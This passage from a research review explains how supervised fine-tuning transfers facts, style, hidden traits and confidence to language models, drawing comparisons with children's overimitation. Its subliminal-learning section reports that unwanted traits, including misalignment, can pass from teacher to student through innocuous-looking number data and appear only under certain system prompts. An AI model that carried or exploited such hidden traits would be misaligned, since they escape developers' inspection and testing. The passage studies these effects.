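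A default response could also keep a model from using facts it has stored. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan prove in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that training on lesser-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even if it has stored the right one. They also find that models fine-tuned on lesser-known facts answer less accurately than models fine-tuned on well-known ones, although both had seen all the facts in pretraining.

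Dang and colleagues found signs of this in the model they trained on invented people. They measured attention to the person's name, or how heavily the model drew on it when producing the first token of the answer. Attention to names fell as accuracy fell, and more sharply when the training set contained no known people for that type of question. This makes sense if the model was learning a default, because using the name has little immediate benefit when every person is unfamiliar.

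The researchers also penalized changes in attention during training, which substantially reduced the errors. But on real-world questions, the answers improved even though attention to the names fell even further under the penalty. Lower attention to names may contribute to the errors, but it can't be the only cause.

### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues compared three possible reasons why models lose facts. If the cause is behavioral, meaning SFT makes the model answer regardless of what it knows, any unknown facts should do similar harm. If the cause is a lack of capacity, meaning new facts push out old ones when storage runs short, the harm should depend on the number of new facts. If the cause is interference, new facts should mainly damage the old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

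To separate these, they taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B invented facts about which country a place is in. In one condition, the places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, the names were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the training method and the countries were the same in both. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in every case.

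The researchers then tested the model on real places that it knew before training and that were not in the training set. After a million facts about name-like places, accuracy was 39 points below its peak. With random identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every size. A shortage of capacity would have lowered accuracy with the identifiers too, since the model had to store just as many facts about them. The behavioral explanation also fits these results poorly, because both conditions trained the model equally to answer questions about places it had never encountered.

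The size of the drop depended more on whether the places had country-like names than on whether the countries were real. In a further test with a million facts, the researchers replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels. The invented names still caused a drop of 38 to 41 points, and the random labels caused a drop of 4.

The researchers also created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the base model's internal representation of each kind was to its representations of real cities. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

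| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Losses rose steadily with similarity. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two extremes, because identifiers differ from place names in many ways and a model might handle these strange strings separately.

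The model's internal representations of the known places also shifted by about 5 percent (measured as one minus the cosine similarity) while it learned the question format, whichever kind of name it was learning. The shift grew no further when the model was learning identifiers, but it reached about 11 percent when the model was learning name-like places.

### How Bergadena can move Milan

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory, which retrieves an answer by comparing a question with everything stored. Each place has a key $k$, a list of numbers that represents its name inside the network. Each country $y$ has an output direction $u_y$, another list of numbers. The memory combines a place's $k$ with each $u_y$ to score each country, and the model answers with the highest-scoring country.

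Suppose the model knows that Milan is in Italy, and fine-tuning now teaches it that Bergadena is in Greece. One training step changes the score of Greece for Milan by approximately

$$\Delta s_{\text{Greece}}(\text{Milan}) = \eta\, \langle u_{\text{Greece}},\, u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u} \rangle\, \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point the same way. The symbol $\bar{u}$ stands for the average direction of the countries the model was predicting for Bergadena, so the first inner product measures how hard the step pushes toward Greece. The second measures how much of that push carries over to Milan. If Bergadena were a random identifier, the step would push toward Greece just as hard, but much less would carry over to Milan.

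In a made-up example, Italy leads Greece by 2 points for Milan, and learning each new Greek town raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.1 points times the overlap between the keys. Greece overtakes Italy after 29 towns if the overlap is 0.7, but needs more than 400 if it is 0.05. In the experiment, the invented places were in many countries, so their effects on the scores partly canceled. But the random remainder can grow with the number of new facts, and the model gets an old fact wrong when another country's score overtakes the correct country's.

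The theory also predicts that facts with a small lead are easier to lose. In the researchers' experiment with real facts, accuracy fell by about 13 points on facts the base model had always answered correctly, and by about 21 points on facts it had answered correctly only some of the time. However, accuracy on facts it had almost never produced fell from around 16 percent to below 5 percent when training contained only well-known facts, and fell much less when training also contained unknown ones. Interference from unknown facts can't explain that loss, and the researchers suggest that training on easy facts makes it harder to recall difficult ones.

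The equation does not reliably predict exact losses. According to the theory, the risk to an old fact rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with it. If the measured similarities were the true overlaps, a million identifiers ($0.45^2 \times 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 200,000) should do far more damage than 10,000 name-like places ($0.71^2 \times 10{,}000$, or about 5,000). They did less: the model lost at most 4 points with the identifiers, compared with 10.3 with the places. The effective overlap of an identifier with a real city must therefore be much lower than 0.45, perhaps because the representations of almost any two names share a large part that carries no information about either. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative, and the experiments support its central idea better than its numerical predictions.

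Damage can spread through similar wording as well as similar names. Dang and colleagues trained a model on reasoning questions about unknown people, then tested it on questions about known people, in both original and rewritten forms. Accuracy fell by 25.6 percent on the original questions. It fell by 16.6 percent on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7 percent on questions with the same meaning but different wording. The unknown people's names were invented and all followed the same pattern, so this experiment varied the wording around the name, whereas Kaplan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and varied the name. Together, the results suggest that damage depends on how much the whole question resembles the training questions. Shared wording isn't enough by itself, because training on the identifier questions did little harm even though they used the same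 wording as the test questions.

### Answers that spill over into other questions

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how training on one answer changes the probability of others. To a first approximation, each change depends on the learning rate, how similarly the model processes the two examples, and the gap between the model's prediction and the demonstrated token. As in Kaplan's equation, a training step meant for one question therefore also affects similar ones.

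Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes the experiments in more detail. The researchers fine-tuned models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from two collections of chat responses. For 500 of the training questions, they tracked the probability of the demonstrated answer and of many alternatives. Rephrased versions of the demonstrated answer became more probable at first because they resembled it. They then became less probable, because the model's probabilities must add up to one and the exact demonstrated wording's gains left less for everything else. Scrambled, ungrammatical sentences lost probability throughout.

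Ren and Sutherland measured the probability that a model would answer question A with the demonstrated answer to question B. This probability rose throughout training, though more slowly than that of the right answer. Training on question B makes its answer more probable in general, and some of that effect carries over to question A. They suggest that a model may therefore use phrases or facts from one training answer when it responds to another question.

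The thesis gives an example from another group's work, in which a model that was asked for Python code imported a function called "fscore" from the library scikit-learn. The library has no such function, but the name could have appeared in the training data in an informal discussion of the "F1 score", such as a forum post. The model apparently reused that informal wording in a program, where it didn't work.

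Ren and Sutherland call their explanation hypothetical, and their experiments fall well short of establishing it. A mismatched answer can become many times more probable and still be too unlikely for the model ever to write. They also did not compare known facts with unknown ones, so the result can't by itself explain why unknown facts do more harm. One possible link is that training on an unfamiliar birth year changes the model more than training on a familiar one, so it could also affect other biographies more.

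### Which explanation fits which error

Interference is the best-supported explanation for lost answers. Training on identifiers and training on name-like places gave the model equal practice in answering unfamiliar questions, but only the name-like places caused it to lose many answers. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that this result is hard to reconcile with a purely behavioral cause, and they are right about the errors they measured.

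But the experiment with identifiers tested the model only on places it had known before training. The guessing explanation is mainly about what a model does when it has nothing to recall, and it doesn't predict much damage to known facts. If the model is nearly certain that Milan is in Italy, then $P(h \mid x)$ is concentrated on Italy, and a model that samples a guess and states it flatly will almost always be right. The experiment therefore doesn't refute guessing as an explanation for invented answers.

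The evidence favors guessing and the default response as explanations for invented answers. Kang and colleagues changed how a model answered unfamiliar questions by changing only the labels on the unfamiliar training examples. Becker and colleagues found that a model refused far less often when demonstrations went beyond its knowledge. Interference could make a model confuse one town with another, but it doesn't explain why a model that used to decline would start answering.

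The default response may also account for some lost answers, particularly when a training set contains only unfamiliar facts of some type. The model could then stop using the name before it has memorized many of the new facts. Interference, by contrast, should grow as the model learns them, so the two causes could operate at different stages of the same training run.

A modified version of the Bergadena experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would begin with a model that already says "I don't know" about places it has never heard of, and train copies of it on new facts about name-like places or random identifiers. They would then ask each copy about two groups of places, counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. One group would be real places that the model knew. The other would be new invented places, which have no right answer. The explanations predict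 different results:

| Explanation | Real places the model knew | Invented places |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Little change | Fewer refusals after training on either kind of name |
| Default response | Little change, unless the model stops using the name | Fewer refusals, with answers that match the mix of countries in the unfamiliar training facts |
| Interference | More errors, mainly after training on name-like places | No general fall in refusals |
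| Spillover | More errors on questions that resemble training questions | Answers borrowed from the most similar training questions |

The invented test places would have to include some with name-like labels and some with identifiers. A model trained on identifiers might learn to guess only about identifiers. If the test used only name-like labels, the model would keep refusing to answer, which would wrongly suggest that it had not learned to guess.

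Another set of copies could learn to answer "I don't know" about the new places instead of naming a country. If guessing causes the invented answers, this should prevent them. If interference causes the lost answers, training on places with similar names should still cause losses, and the model might start saying that it doesn't know where Milan is. Finally, one copy should train on the same number of known facts and no unknown ones. If its refusals fell just as much, the drop would come from losing the habit of refusing rather than from the unknown facts.

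## Style and unintended traits: what else a demonstration carries

Demonstrations carry style as well as facts. Style is the manner of a performance, which could change without changing the result. Content is what a demonstrator says or which steps the demonstrator takes, and skill is the ability to get good results on new tasks. A biography of the botanist might open with a one-sentence summary, run to three paragraphs and stay formal throughout, all of which are features of style. A model could learn the three-paragraph form perfectly and still write nonsense about the next botanist. At the puzzle box, a useless tap is content because it is a separate step, while tapping with two fingers instead of three is style.

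### How children treat the adult's manner

Lyons and colleagues found that the way children worked each mechanism matched the adult's way 75 to 94 percent of the time. Some of these matches may have been coincidence, since the adult's way may also have been the easiest.

When the adult's way was clumsy, children often changed it. On the Cage, 78 percent found an easier grip on the basket, with 56 percent using a handle on its side and 22 percent holding the wire mesh further out. On the Puzzle Box, children preferred to pull the bolt out rather than push it, because the pushing tool was too short to work well.

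Lyons and colleagues conclude that children learn which changes the adult made to the object, such as "the bolt came out", and can still improve on the adult's movements. So the children who copied a useless step were selective about copying its style. SFT rewards a model only for producing the demonstrator's exact words, so the model isn't free to change the style.

### Passing useless actions from child to child

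In a diffusion chain, one child learns from a demonstrator and then demonstrates for the next child, who does the same. Once a child leaves an action out, the later children never see it. If each child had a 90 percent chance of copying a tap, all eight children in a chain would copy it only 43 percent of the time.

McGuigan and Graham, in *Cultural transmission of irrelevant tool actions in diffusion chains*, studied four chains of eight children, aged three or five. Each chain began with a child the researchers had trained as an "expert". When the box was opaque, children of both ages passed the useless actions to the end of the chain. When it was transparent, three-year-olds still passed them on, but five-year-olds had dropped them by the second child. There was apparently only one chain for each combination of age and box, so a single child could have decided the result.

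This is the opposite of the usual age trend with adult demonstrators, but older children don't always copy other children less. *Cultural transmission of tool use in young children* (2008) describes chains in which children kept to the technique they had seen, five-year-olds more reliably than three-year-olds. That technique worked, so the older children had a practical reason to keep it.

*When the Transmission of Culture Is Child's Play* concludes from earlier chain studies that children do not readily overimitate one another. It suggests that the first child in a chain copies the useless steps because an adult demonstrates them in a serious, instructional way, and that the next child, who watches another child instead, has little reason to keep them. But the number of demonstrators may also matter. In McGuigan and Robertson's experiment, children started copying useless actions after watching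 several other children perform them, whereas a child in a chain usually watches only one.

### Imitating ChatGPT

Language models can copy style very well without gaining much skill. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70 percent of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

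The researchers also measured how closely the imitators' style matched ChatGPT's. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question differ somewhat, so they used a second ChatGPT answer as a rough upper limit:

| Measure | Before imitation | After the most imitation data | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
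| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The imitators also picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone and, more usefully, its avoidance of toxic language. But they did not get better at exam questions or programming. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, an imitator wrote an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss errors like this.

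Part of the drop on Natural Questions may come from training the models on chatty data when the test expects short answers. When the researchers instead trained on about 6,000 short ChatGPT answers to similar questions, the scores rose to 22 and 27. So few examples are unlikely to have supplied most of the facts in the test. They probably taught the models to give short answers using facts they already had.

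Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. Later work supports their view that a strong base model matters, but also shows that imitation can improve skill considerably.

### Learning to reason from worked solutions

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, including its long reasoning with false starts and checks. Qwen's score on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024 rose from 16.7 to 56.7 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6 percent.

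The student was much stronger than the models of 2023, and the demonstrations it trained on showed both the answer and how to reach it. It probably also had some of the ability already. On another set of olympiad problems, fine-tuned models did about as well as the original models did when the researchers took the best of 2 to 16 attempts.

To find out what the student was learning, Li and colleagues damaged a smaller set of 4,618 correct solutions in various ways and trained a copy of the model on each version. They also trained one on solutions that reached wrong answers. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests:

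| Demonstrations | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5 |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

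Wrong answers and some random digits did little harm, while breaking the connection between steps removed the whole benefit. Li and colleagues conclude that a demonstration's structure matters more than whether its content is correct. This is true only up to a point, since the score fell to 2.7 percent when they replaced every digit. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain, because removing a fifth of the keywords lowered the score to 62.3 percent, slightly below the score after removing all of them, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that test.

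Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to reproduce the form of good reasoning using a demonstrator with no special training in it. They studied 17,000 successful solutions by a reasoning model and found that 96 percent contained at least three of four kinds of "pivot". These are phrases that signal a change of direction, such as "Wait", "Let me check", "What if" and "Now I see how". They then asked GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to write solutions that used these pivots and moved through set stages of framing, exploring, checking and combining. Scores on the MATH500 test, in percent, were:

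| Demonstrations | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o's reasoning in the set form | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| The same form, altered to reach wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| Answers without reasoning | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |

GPT-4o's skill doesn't fully explain the students' gains. On AIME 2024, the Qwen model rose from 16.7 to 46.7 percent after training on GPT-4o's solutions in this form, although GPT-4o itself scored only 16.7 percent when told to use it. However, the study did not train any students on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the form.

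Lippmann and Yang do not claim that style alone improves reasoning, because even in the altered solutions the reasoning was correct until near the end. Their broad idea of style includes going back to check a calculation, which is partly skill because it can change the answer. The word "Wait" is style in the narrower sense, and Li and colleagues found that a model could learn to reason nearly as well without such words.

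Style can still affect how much a student model learns. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that training a small model on polished solutions from a stronger model can leave it worse at mathematics than training it on its own solutions, apparently because the stronger model's style is harder to learn. *Shape of Thought* reports that solutions by more capable models, all with wrong final answers, sometimes taught reasoning better than solutions written by people. It suggests that this may be because the models' text was closer to what the student would write.

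### Useless steps in a chain of reasoning

The closest thing in a language model's training to a tap on the box is a step in a worked solution that contributes nothing to the answer. Both demonstrations are a sequence of steps leading to a result that anyone can check. Everything needed to judge whether a step helps is also usually on the page, whereas judging the botanist's birth year takes outside knowledge. A learner that left out the unnecessary step and still got the answer would be emulating.

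Models pick up such steps. After Li and colleagues trained a model on shuffled solutions, over 92 percent of its responses began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Models trained on solutions with missing or misplaced steps behaved similarly. One referred to a "Case 2" without having given a "Case 1". Another used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but was no more accurate.

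Some of these habits come from the demonstrator rather than from the problems. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared a distilled model with one trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations. On AIME problems, the distilled model often wrote "wait" and "maybe", while the other almost never did. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, treats shared opening phrases and response templates as signs of distillation.

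A student model can also learn to write at length without learning which problems call for it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), whose title begins with a Chinese idiom for superficial copying, compared how much models wrote on a problem with how long people took to solve it. The correlation was 0.64 for the teacher models, which had learned by reinforcement learning, but it largely disappeared in their distilled students. The paper calls this superficial copying a "cargo cult", after the Melanesian movements whose members, as Hoehl and colleagues recount, built wooden planes and radio stations in the hope of receiving goods like those the Europeans had.

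None of these results clearly shows overimitation. The children still got the turtle out. The models trained on shuffled solutions, however, did worse at mathematics than models trained on intact ones, and may have failed to detect that their steps were useless. A step that looks useless may also help a model, because writing more gives it more computation before it answers.

A better test would use problems that the model can already solve directly. Before training, researchers would ask it to pick out the useless steps in sample solutions, much as Lyons and colleagues asked children which actions were silly. They would then train it on solutions containing such steps and check whether it added them to its own. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes demonstrations that would suit this test, which are meant to make a model's outputs less useful to anyone who trains on them. In its "dead-end"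 style, the teacher uses a wrong method, states a specific wrong answer, retracts it and starts again from scratch to solve the problem. A student model that copied this false start before solving an easy problem would be acting much like a child who copies the tap on the lid.

### Traits hidden in strings of numbers

Anyone who reads the training data can find lists, stock phrases and staged mistakes. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a trait that readers can't find in its demonstrations, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed nearly the same steps:

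1. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved cats.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded every response that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
4. They fine-tuned a student on these responses without showing it the system prompt.
5. They asked the student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

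The student often named cats more than it had before. It can also express the trait in other contexts. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students of a teacher with a preference for owls that mention owls when answering everyday questions. Preferences for animals are harmless, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that other researchers have found misalignment (tendencies that developers don't want) passing from teacher to student in the same way.

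The size of the effect varies a lot. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a teacher's preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions would pass to students. It did in seven of eight models, but the shift ranged from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. Students may also learn a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related preferences, such as those for other animals in the same group, tend to increase together, and that a related preference often increases more than the one the teacher had.

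### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found this transfer when teacher and student began as the same model, but not between models that started from different random parameters. Their theory explains why a shared start should help. Suppose a small change $\delta$ to the shared parameters gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If training penalizes the squared difference, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by

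$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\, J^\top J\, \delta$$

where $J^\top$, the transpose of $J$, turns a gap in outputs into a change in parameters. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$\langle \Delta\theta, \delta \rangle \approx \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and moves it toward that change whenever the change affects the numbers.

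In a made-up model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, the number output is $a + 0.5b$, and $b$ also controls how much the model likes cats. Raising the teacher's $b$ by 1 raises its number output by 0.5. Training the student to match this output raises its $a$ by $0.5\eta$ and its $b$ by $0.25\eta$, so it also comes to like cats slightly more. In a model initialized differently, the parameter in the same position might have nothing to do with cats.

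The argument covers only one small step and, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, does not guarantee that later steps continue in the same direction, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They added three meaningless outputs to the usual ten and trained the teacher on real digits. They trained the student, which had the same starting point, only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

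The student could then recognize 55 percent of real digits, compared with about 10 percent by guessing. On average, its training steps pointed only very slightly toward better digit recognition, but 78 percent of them pointed at least slightly that way, and the small gains added up. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student still matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

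The theory also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, but in the cat experiment only its prompt differs. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed over half of the trait. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, the vector did not make the model prefer the animal, and students did not learn the preference either.

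### Is a shared start necessary?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it isn't. They used small Pythia models, some of which differed in their starting parameters, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher:

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
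|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer was much stronger and more reliable when the models shared a starting point, but some occurred without one, even between models with different architectures. The largest effects between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text, so these effects may be larger than they would be in practice.

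Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The trait transferred best when this set was a moderate size, and did not transfer when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the parameters, though in a far smaller model.

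The system prompt can matter just as much. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on the outputs of a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With that prompt, 98 percent of the student's answers about its favorite animal mentioned wolves. With the standard Qwen prompt, about 1 percent did, compared with 9 percent before training. A developer who tested the student only with the standard prompt would have missed the trait.

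### How hidden is a hidden trait?

Readers can't see some of these traits, but a simple count would reveal them. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each number came first. In Pythia models, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained, which means that the frequency of the numbers carried much of the preference. In OLMo models, only 5 to 36 percent remained. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers among responses removed most of the effect, which suggests that the order of the numbers mattered more in those models.

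In another form of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues kept the target animal out of the text, but the teacher's probabilities could still favor it. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, excluding animal names greatly reduced the transfer. Here, an inspector would have to check the probabilities as well as the text.

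Subliminal learning is therefore a poor match for overimitation. A child who copies an unnecessary tap has watched the adult do it, but a student model that comes to prefer owls has seen only numbers, which contain no unnecessary step for the model or a human reader to notice.

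## Confidence: how certainty passes from demonstrator to learner

A demonstrator's certainty is usually visible in the wording. When a learner copies that wording, three kinds of confidence can differ: the probability the learner itself gives to its answer (internal confidence), how sure the answer sounds (expressed confidence), and how sure the demonstrator had reason to be (warranted confidence).

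A writer with the encyclopedia open should say of the botanist, "She was born in 1847." A writer who half remembers the entry should say, "She was probably born in 1847, but I'm not certain." Each wording fits what the writer knows. A model that gives 1847 a probability of 0.4 will state the year flatly if it learned from the first writer and hedge if it learned from the second. Its confidence is the same in both cases, and only the hedged wording fits it. If the probability were 0.99, only the flat wording would fit.

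Hedges copied from demonstrators are often right for the model too, because people tend to hedge about obscure subjects, which models also tend to know less about. The copied wording conveys the wrong level of certainty where the demonstrator's knowledge differs from the model's, for instance when the demonstrator has looked something up.

### Do children copy people who say they know?

Wood, Kendal and Flynn (2012), in *Context-dependent model-based biases in cultural transmission*, tested whether a demonstrator's claim to knowledge affects overimitation. They showed 85 five-year-olds a video of a woman or a five-year-old girl walking up to a transparent puzzle box. The demonstrator said either that she had played with it many times and knew exactly how to do it, or that she had never seen it and didn't know how. The researchers checked that every child had understood her.

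The children then watched a pair of hands get a sticker out of the box. Five of the actions were useless: removing two bolts and tapping an internal barrier three times. The hands belonged to a small adult in every condition, so the children could not tell the demonstrator's age or knowledge from the movements.

Children who thought they were watching an adult copied 2.64 of the useless actions on average, compared with 1.79 for those who thought they were watching a child. Children copied an average of 2.05 when the demonstrator claimed knowledge and 1.71 when the demonstrator claimed ignorance, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The two pairs of figures aren't directly comparable because, judging by the overall averages, the first covers only the children's second attempts, when they copied more, and the second covers both attempts.

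The study had only 20 to 23 children in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of professed knowledge. Children did copy a knowledgeable adult significantly more than an ignorant child. They also copied significantly more on their second attempt than on their first when the demonstrator had claimed to know the game, but the increase was not significant when she had claimed ignorance. *Who do children copy?*, a review by the same researchers (Wood, Kendal and Flynn), at one point cites the experiment as evidence that professed knowledge increases the copying of useless actions, a stronger claim than these results support.

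### Whom children believe

A speaker's claim to know something has a clearer effect when children are deciding what to believe. Jaswal and Malone found in 2007 that three-year-olds were more likely to accept a name for an object from someone who said "This is a spoon" than from someone who said "I think this is a spoon". *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (2005), by Koenig and Harris, reports that three- and four-year-olds trusted knowledgeable speakers over ignorant ones, but only the four-year-olds preferred speakers who had been accurate before.

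In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) tested whether children would trust a confident speaker who had been wrong over a hesitant one who had been right. They showed 96 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women making conflicting claims about unfamiliar animals. One woman sounded sure, and the other shrugged and said "I guess". Children with no other information sided with the confident woman on 58.8 percent of trials. Other children had first heard her say that whales live in the ground, while the hesitant woman correctly said that they live in water. These children sided with the confident woman on only 40.5 percent of trials. The drop came mainly from the older half of the group, who sided with her 32 percent of the time. The younger half did so 49 percent of the time, which is about chance.

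Calibration is harder to judge, because a child has to consider confidence and accuracy together. Tenney and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011) with a story about a ball that went through a window. Two witnesses confidently blamed different boys. Both were also sure that the day was sunny, and they were right. One was sure the ball was red, while the other thought "maybe" it was blue. The children and adults then learned that the ball was white. Both witnesses had made the same number of mistakes, but one had known she might be wrong. Adults switched to believing her, whereas five- and six-year-olds continued to believe the witness who had been sure of everything. Adults who had to do a second task at the same time responded like the children.

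Later studies differ on when this ability appears. Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, tested 662 children aged 3 to 12. In one experiment, two people spoke confidently about what was inside closed boxes, but only one had looked. From about the age of four, children preferred to learn from the one who had looked. This test may be easier than Tenney's, because a child could pass it just by trusting people who look before they speak. When both people were hesitant, even seven- and eight-year-olds did not take into account whether the hesitation was justified.

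In *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) used a machine that played music when someone put the right block on it. A speaker recommended a block, either with certainty or as a guess, and the other block then turned out to work better. Adults were more forgiving of speakers who had admitted to guessing. Four-year-olds' choices best fitted a mathematical model based only on whether a speaker had been right, and three-year-olds showed little sign of tracking even that.

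### Why actions and statements may follow different rules

The contrast may arise partly because a successful demonstration provides its own evidence. A child can't check whether a fish is called a lanternfish, so the speaker's apparent knowledge is one of the few clues the child has. But a demonstrator who says she doesn't know how to open a box and then opens it has shown that her method works, so her earlier claim of ignorance matters less.

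Children may also copy actions for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A child who taps a box to be like an adult has no reason to stop just because the adult is new to the game. The normative explanation fits copying a newcomer less well, since someone who has never seen a game is a poor guide to its rules.

Young children also seem especially inclined to trust speech. In one experiment, an adult repeatedly misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was. Those who heard her say the wrong location kept believing her, while those who saw her mark it with an arrow soon learned to look elsewhere.

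But the experiments also differ in design. Most studies of trust make children choose between two conflicting speakers, while Wood and colleagues showed each child one demonstrator using one method. A child who had seen an expert and a novice use different methods might have preferred the expert's. Two-year-olds are also more likely to imitate people who look confident than people who look unsure. So the evidence doesn't support a strict rule that confidence affects belief but not action.

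### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

A child can discount a confident speaker who has been wrong, but SFT has no equivalent. If ten writers answered the same question, six with 1847 and four with 1848, the loss would be lowest when the model gave 1847 a probability of 0.6. But a training set usually contains only one answer to each question, so the loss keeps falling until that answer's probability reaches 1. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) argue in *PRISM* that this can amplify overconfident imitation of unsupported claims.

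*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how SFT affects internal confidence. The researchers fine-tuned six models of up to 14 billion parameters on English-to-Afrikaans translation, questions about a passage, and school mathematics. They computed 12 confidence scores for each model and task, based on token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, or both.

To judge a score, the researchers discarded answers in order, starting with the least confident, and tracked the average quality of those that remained. If $A$ is the area under the resulting curve, the prediction-rejection ratio is

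$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{ideal}}$ comes from discarding the worst answers first. A ratio of 1 means that the score ranks answers perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The ratio differs somewhat from calibration in the usual sense, because a model that gave its right answers a confidence of 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.8 would have a ratio of 1, even though its confidence in the wrong ones would be far too high.

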